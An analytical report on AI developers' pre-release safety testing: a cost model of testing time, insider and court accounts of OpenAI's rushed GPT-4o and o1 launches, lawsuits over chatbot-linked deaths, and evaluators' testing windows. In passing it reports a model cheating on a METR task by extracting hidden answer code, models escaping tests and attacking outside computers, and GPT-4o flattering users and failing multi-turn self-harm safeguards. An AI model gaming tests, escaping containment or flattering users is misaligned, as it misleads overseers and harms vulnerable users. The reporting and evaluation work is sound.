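where *L* is the cost of a flawed release and *c* is the cost of a week's delay. The first term shrinks as testing goes on and the second grows. The total is lowest when one more week would save exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

*t** = 4 × log₂(0.1 × ln 2 × *L*/*c*)

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Case | *L* | *c* | Best testing time | Chance that a flaw remains |
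|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $500 million | $10 million | 7.2 weeks | 11.5% |
| A rival is about to launch | $500 million | $30 million | 0.8 weeks | 34.6% |
| All harm counted | $2 billion | $10 million | 15.2 weeks | 2.9% |

In the second case, the rival's launch would draw customers away, which triples the cost of delay. The developer cuts its testing from seven weeks to 0.8, even though its estimate of the danger hasn't changed. It might skip testing altogether, because testing for 0.8 weeks saves it less than $2 million compared with not testing. If delay costs more than roughly $35 million a week, the formula gives a testing time of zero.

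The third case counts everyone's losses from a flawed release, and the developer bears only a quarter of them. The cost of delay stays at its original value because a customer who moves to a rival is a loss to the developer but a gain to the rival, so the public loses only the weeks it spends without the better product.

Even with no close rival, then, the developer tests for less than half as long as the public interest requires. Removing the rival would add about six weeks of testing but still leave it eight weeks too short, because most of the harm falls on others. Critics who blame competition for all inadequate testing overlook this second cause.

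The numbers in this example are made up, and the steady halving is optimistic, since some tests stop finding anything new however long they run. The example also can't show how often companies behave this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that companies often cut short their planned safety evaluations when responding to a rival's breakthrough, but showing that this happens often requires evidence from actual launches.

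### Safer techniques, riskier choices

Better safety techniques can lead a developer to release a model sooner without making the released model any safer. Suppose a new training method halves the chance that a model has a flaw before testing, from 40% to 20%. With no close rival, the developer's best testing time drops from 7.2 weeks to 3.2, and the released model has the same 11.5% chance of a flaw as before.

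Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a 2022 model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which developers trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance less dangerous, but companies respond by building more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals. Economists call this risk compensation. In the model, it can cancel the benefit completely, while with seatbelts and bicycle helmets it usually cancels only part of it.

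The effect disappears when a company already pushes performance as far as it can. Such a company has no more risk to take on, so any improvement makes its systems safer. In the invented example, a developer that does no testing cannot test less. Small safety advances may therefore help most with the least careful companies. In the model, total risk can even rise after a breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

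Faster testing has a better effect than a safer starting point. If new tools let the developer halve the chance of a flaw every two weeks instead of every four, its best testing time falls from 7.2 weeks to 5.6, and the chance that a flaw remains falls from 11.5% to 5.8%. A shorter testing period can therefore leave less risk, so its length is weak evidence of whether testing was adequate without knowing how much the testers got done.

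### Forces that favour caution

Companies also have reasons to be careful, most of which raise *L*, the developer's own loss from a flawed release. In the example, each doubling of *L* adds four weeks of testing.

Concern for reputation can discourage a company from releasing a model too early if customers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, because ordinary buyers cannot inspect a complex model and mostly learn about its safety from its failures. The company may also misjudge the danger. Companies also partly share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, could devastate the whole sector. Each company therefore has a stronger reason to want its rivals to be careful than to pay for care itself.

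Business customers can do more than the public to make sure a model is adequately tested. A bank can ask for test results before it signs, hire its own testers and write penalties into the contract. A developer that earns most of its money from such customers should therefore be under more pressure to test than one that depends on individual subscribers. But a bank can also move its work to whichever new model writes the best software, which raises the cost of delay and so adds to the pressure to release early.

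Liability makes the developer pay for harm to other people. If the developer in the example had to cover the full $2 billion, it would test for about 15 weeks without a close rival and about nine with one. Nine weeks is longer than it would test with neither a rival nor liability. In practice, victims have to show which company's model harmed them, and Askell and colleagues point out that some harms, such as declining trust in online sources, are too diffuse to trace to anyone. The damages from a large enough disaster could also exceed what a company can pay, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little sign of this problem among the major AI developers.

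If regulation requires every developer to test for 15 weeks, rivals can't use those weeks to take customers, so competition adds much less to what a developer loses by waiting. Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally keep lowering safety standards to compete. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

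*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it to particular uses. Weak standards that apply only to the specialists can reduce safety, perhaps because the creator leaves more of the work to them. Suitable standards for both can make the AI safer and improve its performance compared with no regulation. A government that regulated only the firms building medical or legal products on top of a model might therefore reduce safety.

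### The case for learning from use

Iterative deployment is the idea that a company should release successive models early because it will learn things from real use that it cannot learn in the laboratory. This differs from the theory discussed so far, in which flaws can be found only by testing before release.

OpenAI gave an early version of the argument in 2019 to explain its staged release of GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company recalled fearing that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then saw people use GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run games, and found minimal evidence of misuse. The people it saw discussing misuse online showed little technical understanding. OpenAI could not have learned from laboratory tests who would want to misuse the model or how capable they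 would be.

OpenAI also argued that society needs time to adjust. It hoped that the gaps between releases would let researchers find ways to reduce misuse and let the public become a little more sceptical of what it read. By this reasoning, holding models back makes the eventual jump larger. If OpenAI had withheld all four sizes of GPT-2 until the last was ready, the public would have encountered the largest model without first getting used to one a twelfth its size.

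Secrecy may not have worked for long. Students at two universities reproduced GPT-2 on their own, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on withholding the model. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) defend their decision to publish a model's weights. They argue that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse and mainly stops researchers outside a few companies from studying large models.

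This is a serious argument, because a fault that appears only in real use won't be found by another month of testing before release. But it doesn't justify skipping the tests that do work. Suppose a quarter of the flaws in the invented example are of this kind, so that the chance of a flaw can never fall below 10% before release. The best testing time for the developer then falls from 7.2 weeks to 5.5, and the best time with all harm counted falls from 15.2 weeks to 13.5. Testing should therefore be a little shorter, but the developer now has a reason to release more narrowly or not at all, since whoever gets the model is exposed to the remaining 10% chance of a flaw.

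Learning from use also requires somebody to notice the harm. OpenAI monitored public forums, but conceded that it could not rule out misuse by governments and sophisticated criminals, who are hard to observe. Ordinary errors can be just as hard to spot. A person who receives a plausible but wrong answer about a medicine may never connect the answer with any harm that follows, let alone report it.

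For iterative deployment to work, the harm also has to be reversible. Askell and colleagues warn that a "wait and see" policy leaves customers and the public exposed, which is worst when a failure is catastrophic or permanent. Askell and Brundage also helped write OpenAI's report on GPT-2 that same year. The two positions are compatible, because it makes sense to learn from use when mistakes are easy to undo and to test first when they are not. Nobody can recall published weights, so they are a poor fit for iterative deployment.

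Finally, the number of users has to stay limited while the company is learning. With a larger release, the company finds a fault sooner, but the fault harms more people before it is repaired. For example, a fault might harm one user in 100,000 each week, and the company might need 20 cases to recognise the pattern and then two weeks to repair it. With a million users, it sees the twentieth case after two weeks, and the fault harms 20 more people during the repair. With 700 million users, it sees the twentieth case within half an hour, but the fault harms another 14,000 people during the repair. Only the record of failures after release can show whether companies have in fact caught and corrected such faults in time.

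Even if all these conditions hold, early release can be criticized as unfair. Volunteers in a drug trial know that the drug is being tested and agree to take part, but someone who opens a chatbot for help with a letter may not know that its maker is still finding out what it does. The company gets revenue and knowledge from the release, while some early users are harmed in the process of making the product safer for later ones.

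Defenders of early release can reply that people choose to use these products, often benefit from them, and would lose that benefit if the company waited. This argument is reasonable for a programmer who signs up for a preview and knows what that means. It is much weaker for a child or someone in a mental health crisis, and it doesn't apply to people who never used the product, such as the target of a fraud that a model helped to write. Limiting a preview to informed adult volunteers would meet much of the objection to early release, but they would be less likely to run into the faults that appear only when a user is very young, ill or frightened.

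## What insiders and sworn witnesses say about launch deadlines

The most detailed insider account of how a rival affected a launch is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference.

### The launch of GPT-4o

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reconstructed the launch for Fortune from interviews with current and former employees and others who knew how the company worked. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements.

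Their sources say OpenAI knew that Google would use the conference to present new AI features and hint at a model much like GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google, so it scheduled its own launch for the day before. That left the safety teams nine days to assess the model, and one source recalls people working more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes postponed launches at their request, against the wishes of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. The teams had not finished or verified all their tests when the model came out, although their preliminary view was that it was safe.

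The Washington Post had published a similar account earlier that year, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three anonymous people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. One of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The early party planning proves little, since companies book events in advance and the employees expected the model to pass.

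The Post reports that the tests took one week, while Fortune's source said nine days. Neither report gives the start and end dates. Both figures could be right, because the Post was describing the tests for catastrophic risks and Fortune's source was talking about safety assessments in general. The account of the plea to Murati comes from a single Fortune source, but the Post also reports that employees complained about the compressed schedule.

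A representative of the team that ran the catastrophic-risk tests gave the Post OpenAI's side, also anonymously. He had seen in April that the schedule would be tight, and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said one week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team agreed afterwards not to work that way again.

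The fallback plan is the best argument in OpenAI's favour. If it was genuine, a bad test result could still have changed which model the public received, even though the launch date was fixed. The plan could only work if the tests revealed a problem within the week and somebody had time to read the results. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews such results, that its members would have little time to do so.

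OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with the representative's account, because his team found a week uncomfortably short and would presumably have taken longer if readiness alone had set the date.

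The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI learned after the launch. The company had promised not to release a model it rated "high" or "critical" on any of its safety measures, and it had rated GPT-4o "medium" for its ability to persuade people. According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold, and told colleagues that the true rating might be "high". OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flawed method in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely.

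Outsiders cannot tell who was right without seeing the test results. The appeal to safe use is the weaker part of the company's reply, because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a conspiracy theory is unlikely to report it as a safety problem. Whoever was right, the two sides argued after the public already had the model. With a few more weeks, the researcher might have found the worrying result, and the company might have found the flaw in it, before anyone had to decide whether to release the model.

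There is good evidence that a rival's event set GPT-4o's launch date and that the date limited the testing. The strongest evidence is what OpenAI's own representative conceded, since he had every reason to make the process look good. Grieving families have since gone to court over the separate question of whether the testing was inadequate.

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, became their son's closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They blame this on GPT-4o's launch, which they say made proper safety testing impossible.

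Much of what they say about the launch repeats the press accounts, so it is not independent confirmation of them. In several places it also goes further:

| What the Raines allege | What the earlier press accounts say |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, and Altman moved the launch forward | Google's conference largely dictated the date; neither account mentions a later plan |
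| OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into one week | Testing took a week, or nine days; neither account says how long OpenAI had planned |
| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | Murati told them that the date could not change |
| After the launch, the engineer William Saunders described a pattern of rushed safety work | Saunders had resigned in February, three months before the launch |

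The Raines may have evidence for the stronger versions of their claim that they have not yet shown. A dated schedule could confirm that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o months later than it did. That plan is still only an allegation, and no court has found that OpenAI did what the complaint describes.

The most useful new material in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. According to the Raines, it shows that GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one request and recorded one answer, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns, which is how people use a chatbot. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing a product built for long conversations.

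If they are right, the main problem was the design of the tests rather than their length, and nine more days of single questions would have produced the same reassuring score. The comparison leaves some doubt about the original launch, because the multi-turn conversations may have been harder in other ways and OpenAI changed GPT-4o after its release, including in an April 2025 update that made it overly flattering. The test that OpenAI published in 2025 does show that testing could catch this kind of fault, which counts against any claim that only real use could have revealed it. It doesn't show that OpenAI's staff would have run something similar in 2024 if they had had the time.

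The Raines also say that the hurry forced OpenAI to issue contradictory written rules for the model's behaviour, which told it to refuse requests about self-harm but to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. Such rules could well conflict in a conversation with a suicidal teenager. But careful people also write conflicting rules, and the complaint offers no direct evidence that another month would have produced better ones.

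The week of rushed testing that the Post reports also addressed a different kind of risk from the harm the Raines allege. The team was looking for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and more time for those tests would not obviously have revealed how the model treats a lonely boy over several months. The Raines would need to show that the deadline also cut short the work on self-harm, or that OpenAI would have used extra time to begin it.

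OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its lawyers as saying that, so far as the death has any "cause", Adam's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT contributed to it. The Raines answer that anyone could have foreseen how he used it. This dispute matters for testing because a company can only test for uses it foresees, and it does not seem unusual for a teenager to start using ChatGPT for homework and then talk to it about his feelings.

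### Where the lawsuits stand

In November 2025, seven more sets of plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. They alleged in their petition that OpenAI designed and distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted it for twelve cases on 3 February. The judge found the cases complex enough to coordinate and paused them until a trial judge took over, but he made no finding about OpenAI's testing.

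A federal ruling that April was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT that, his family says, fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate sued in federal court and his mother's estate in state court. OpenAI wanted the federal case dismissed as a duplicate, but the judge let both continue because their claims differed enough. The ruling did not address whether the claims in either case are true.

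Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming its products were safe. They also accuse it of moving from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing, citing whistleblowers and other people inside the company. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*. On 1 December 2026, KQED described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

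OpenAI could raise several defences that would not require a court to examine its testing. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) mentions the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for content others post. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a service, whereas product liability law applies to products. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the plaintiff objected to specific features of its design, but other courts may decide differently.

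A final verdict might therefore do little to settle whether OpenAI launched too early. Under the California rule that the Raines rely on, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A jury could find ChatGPT defective even if OpenAI had tested it for a year. It could also rule for OpenAI because of Section 230 without deciding whether nine days were enough. The negligence claims are more relevant to that question because they concern how carefully the company behaved.

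The documents disclosed in the lawsuits may be more useful than the verdicts for judging whether OpenAI rushed its launches. Launch schedules, messages between testers and executives, and lists of tests that OpenAI planned and then dropped would show far more than any newspaper's anonymous sources can.

### o1 and the shrinking testing window

OpenAI launched its next major model, o1, on 12 September 2024. A source told the Fortune reporters that Altman pushed for a release almost as soon as the model had finished its main training. OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and Altman wanted to show investors that the company was still ahead.

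According to the same source, some employees thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many of the teams under Murati believed it was not ready, but executives overruled them. The team that normally makes a model more helpful and safer before launch was still working on o1 weeks after the launch.

The source describes a wish to impress investors, whereas the pressure behind GPT-4o was a date set by a rival's event. The objections are also harder to interpret, because "not ready" can mean that a model gives uneven answers or that it is dangerous, and the source mentions both. OpenAI had released only a preview and a smaller version, which limited what users received but not how many users there were.

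OpenAI answered through Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, who both sat on its board's safety committee. They said that the release showed the company's "rigorous evaluations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. Unlike the critics, they spoke under their own names. But they were defending a process they oversaw, and they did not say in their statement whether anyone had objected.

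By April 2025, testers often had only days to assess OpenAI's models, according to the Financial Times. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the newspaper's report, in which eight people, including OpenAI staff and members of outside groups, described less time, fewer resources and less thorough tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the report's comparison of six months for testing GPT-4 with only days for o3, a newer model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless".

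This account draws on eight sources, which makes it broader than Fortune's. They say OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, a plainly commercial motive. Better tools can shorten testing without weakening it, so the complaint about thoroughness matters more than the number of days. That complaint suggests that such tools had not made up for the lost time, at least in the view of the people using them.

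The Financial Times' sources describe haste, but not a decision to overrule anyone. A tester who calls the schedule reckless in a newspaper may or may not have asked the company for more time.

### People who left

Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers resigned in 2024, and critics often cite their departures as evidence of rushed launches. Jan Leike, who led research on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement deserves some weight because he made it under his own name and gave up a senior position. But he also complained that his team lacked computing power for its research, which is different from too little testing before a launch, and he later joined Anthropic, a rival.

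The Raines present Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, as part of an exodus that the GPT-4o launch triggered. The company did announce his resignation the day after the launch, but he also had reasons to leave that were unrelated to GPT-4o. He had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November and had stayed away from the company since Altman's return.

Saunders gives the most relevant testimony of the three. Speaking under his own name in a podcast interview, he said that as an employee he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. However, he described a pattern, and he left in February 2024, so he could not have seen the final weeks before the GPT-4o launch.

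Kahn and colleagues report that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left within six months. Some who stayed were glad, because they thought their former colleagues worried too much and were reluctant ever to release a product. That view is self-serving in a company that depends on its products, but it is partly fair, because people who leave over safety tend to be those who were most worried about it. Their testimony is therefore not a representative sample of staff opinion.

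### Testimony under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024 for turning itself into a profit-making business. Some former insiders testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Murati testified by recorded video that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts the testimony from a report in The Verge.

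This testimony is serious because it describes an attempt to get around a safety check and comes from the executive Altman was allegedly trying to convince. She was describing what she heard herself, but only the lawyers could confirm first-hand whether they had cleared the model. Harrison Dupré does not report that a launch date was the reason for the alleged attempt, or that the model reached the public without a review. The testimony therefore gives more reason to doubt how well OpenAI followed its own rules than to believe it rushed a launch.

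Murati left OpenAI and now runs her own AI company, so she gains if customers and researchers think less of Altman. But she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify his dismissal, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026), which makes a simple grudge less likely. If Fortune's source is right about GPT-4o, she herself refused the testers more time.

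Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication". This was a failure of oversight, because a board that does not know about a launch cannot ask how the company tested the product. But a company can also fail to tell its board about a well-tested product, and her words do not describe a shortened test or a tester who objected. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

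Two other former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk, but neither side*. Those concerns had contributed to his brief dismissal in 2023. A law firm that later investigated the dismissal for a new board found a breakdown in trust but concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

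The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge had made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or on how it tested its models, so the verdict neither confirms what the witnesses said about safety reviews nor casts doubt on it.

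### The employees' emails

Two OpenAI employees told The New York Times that executives had put the release schedule ahead of their security warnings. The newspaper saw messages in which they raised concerns, months before the Hugging Face incident, about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during testing. No other account links a rejected warning to a release date so directly.

The full article, which DT Next reprinted, adds that the employees say the company introduced no further security measures in response. They had also asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They say executives dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly.

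The emails are better evidence than memories because people wrote the warning before the damage occurred, so hindsight cannot have produced it. But the public has seen only the Times's description of the emails, and the newspaper is in a legal dispute with OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses in the article. OpenAI defended its handling of such reports, but its spokesperson Drew Pusateri conceded that it needed "to move faster" on security.

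The warning was also narrower than one about early release. The employees wanted better supervision of models inside the company and did not, in the messages as described, say that a finished product was unfit for the public.

### Overruled objections and mere haste

A short schedule may reflect good planning, and a tester who grumbles may be wrong. The claim that commercial pressure shortened testing is much stronger when somebody asked for more time or more care and an executive refused because of a date. Only two of the accounts clearly describe this:

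| Account | Basis | Did a deadline override an objection? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Anonymous sources; OpenAI concedes a tight schedule | Yes: testers asked for more time and Murati refused |
| o1, September 2024 | Mostly one anonymous source | Partly: executives overruled objections, but to impress investors and with no fixed date |
| Saunders on launches before February 2024 | A named former employee, not under oath | Not shown: he describes haste |
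| Tests cut to days, April 2025 | Eight anonymous people | Not shown: they describe haste |
| Murati on the safety board | Sworn, about what Altman told her | Not shown: an alleged attempt to skip a review, with no deadline mentioned |
| Zilis on ChatGPT | Sworn, with close ties to Musk | Not shown: a complaint that the board was not consulted |
| Employees' emails, 2026 | Messages that reporters saw; two anonymous employees | Yes: but the warning concerned monitoring during tests |

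The sworn accounts are less relevant than the anonymous ones. Witnesses under oath have a strong reason not to lie, but the lawyers in Musk's case mainly wanted to know whether Altman was honest. The anonymous sources discussed testing, but readers cannot check who they were or what they stood to gain. Confidentiality agreements are part of the reason these sources stayed anonymous. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so they could warn regulators about risks.

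These accounts come from fewer witnesses than it might seem, because some of the same people are behind several of the articles and lawsuits. The articles about testing being cut to days all go back to one report in the Financial Times. The Raines' allegations about the launch draw heavily on earlier journalism, and the state lawsuits also cite insiders.

### The evidence is mostly about one company

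Almost all of this testimony concerns OpenAI. The company launched the product that started the race, it has lost many senior employees, and Musk's lawsuit put its former leaders under oath. These facts could explain the imbalance, though OpenAI may also have been more careless than its rivals. A company whose staff stay or keep quiet would leave much less evidence, even if it treated its testers the same way.

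The same sources say little about other companies, and most of it concerns security. According to the New York Times article, Google, Meta and Anthropic have each disclosed that models escaped from a test and attacked outside computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the newspaper that the trouble was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, but that its competitors were not much better. Neither the disclosures nor his comments show that any of those companies launched a model over a tester's objection.

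Character.AI, a much smaller company than OpenAI, faced a lawsuit over a user's death first. The two law firms behind many of the ChatGPT cases filed the suit in October 2024 and also named Google as a defendant. Like the ChatGPT suits, it alleges that the chatbot is a defective product, and a court can judge the design without knowing who set the launch date. A fair comparison of the companies would require the same internal records from each, beginning with the original launch schedule and any request from a tester to change it.

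## What published records show about the length and disclosure of testing

The best-known figures on the length of testing, six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3, come from anonymous sources in the Financial Times. Some external evaluators have since published the dates on which they had access to a model. These dates are more reliable than the sources' memories, but they cover only external testing, and the developer has access to the model throughout.

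### Two weeks with one model

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second one on 7 November. On the 11th it learned that the second was the final version. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have distorted the results and that it should ideally run its tests again. On the 14th it sent OpenAI a draft report. One could accurately say that METR had two weeks in all, one week between receiving the final version and sending the draft, or two days after the bug warning.

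METR measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an error range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR thinks even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the dangers it was studying, such as a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, so an error of an hour didn't matter. Even a hurried test can be adequate when the result is this far below the dangerous level, but a closer result calls for more precision than a much longer test may provide.

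METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, and did not verify them independently. Another month with the model might not have helped METR check them, since several concerned how OpenAI had trained the model and what it was allowed to do inside the company.

### Testing windows since GPT-4

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours conversing with them, and SecureBio ran its automated question sets at least ten times each. The newer checkpoint scored 52% on a test of practical virology, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it. SecureBio learned a good deal that week about what the model knew, but not how well the finished product would resist a determined attacker, because it did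 not systematically try to break the model's safeguards and OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for the assessment.

Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the Financial Times report.

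| Model and release | Testing window | Who had access, and to what | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | OpenAI's testers | Press: the Financial Times, via The Decoder and City AM |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week or nine days | OpenAI's safety teams | Press: the Washington Post and Fortune |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week | METR: an earlier checkpoint | Evaluator: METR |
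| o3, April 2025 | "Days" | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Press: the Financial Times, via *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | METR: early and final checkpoints | Evaluator: METR |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | One week | SecureBio: two checkpoints without biology filters | Evaluator: SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Length not given | METR: the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Evaluator: METR (2026) |
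| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days | METR: the model and company material | Developer: Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None before release | AISI | Press: the Financial Times, via Ticong |

The figures drop steeply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but show no clear trend after that. METR's access grew from one week with GPT-4.5 to ten business days with Mythos 5.1. The drop also depends on a single press figure for GPT-4, which seems to cover the whole period of testing, whereas most of the later figures cover only one team's access. If OpenAI had tested o3 itself for five months and then given outsiders a week, the table would show a steep drop even though the whole period of testing had become only slightly shorter.

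The table does not show the decline that testers described to Axios in July 2026, when they said they now get days instead of weeks. Both accounts could be accurate, because METR is well known and may get better access than smaller organisations. The table also contains almost no information about most developers. Of the 15 evaluations dated in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the model's developer took part in 12, all of which concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

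Even if the testing period stays the same length, it may allow less testing as models improve, because more capable models have to be tested on longer tasks, which take more work to write, run and grade. METR's best estimate of the time horizon rose from under three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, though METR does not trust the second figure. In November 2025, METR had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, and it graded two of these by hand.

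### When more time would help

Testing a model too briefly usually makes it look weaker than it is. A language model needs extra software, called a scaffold, to work through a long task, and testers often have to try several scaffolds to get its best performance. After evaluating o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini in "a relatively short time", METR said it had used only simple scaffolds and expected higher scores with more effort. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* made the remark widely known. METR had a similar problem in 2024 with o1-preview, which did no better than the best public models in its tests. METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

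Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol hampered METR's evaluation more than lack of time did. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR put the time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these a robust measurement, and relied instead on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. Extra weeks with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating and left the same problem of how to score it.

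An evaluator's own staff and priorities can also shorten a test, even when there is no launch date to meet. In 2025 METR tested several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. It spent roughly one workday drawing out each model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and no developer set that limit.

### What the number of days leaves out

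The testers who spoke to Axios often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps how many requests it will accept. They quickly reach the cap and can't run large evaluations in the time they have. An organisation with its own connection could do more testing in less time. For example, if a connection accepts 10,000 requests a day, five organisations sharing it equally can each send 14,000 in a week, while one organisation using it alone could send 20,000 in two days.

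Automation further weakens the link between how long testing lasts and how thorough it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 programming tasks from the company's internal use. If a person took ten minutes to check each result, the work would take 9,000 hours, or more than four working years. Automation therefore lets OpenAI do far more testing per week than it could by hand, though an automated grader may miss the same fault in every task. Conversations like SecureBio's are much harder to speed up.

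OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.6 went through its "most extensive evaluation period yet". It was describing a mix of human red-teaming and large-scale automated testing, so "extensive" could refer to either the number of tests or the number of weeks. *GPT-5.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar passage from the system card, in which OpenAI calls its testing of safeguards more intensive than for any earlier release and says that it will continue during the limited preview. This makes it hard to say when the testing period ended. Including the preview would make the period longer, but some customers already had the model by then.

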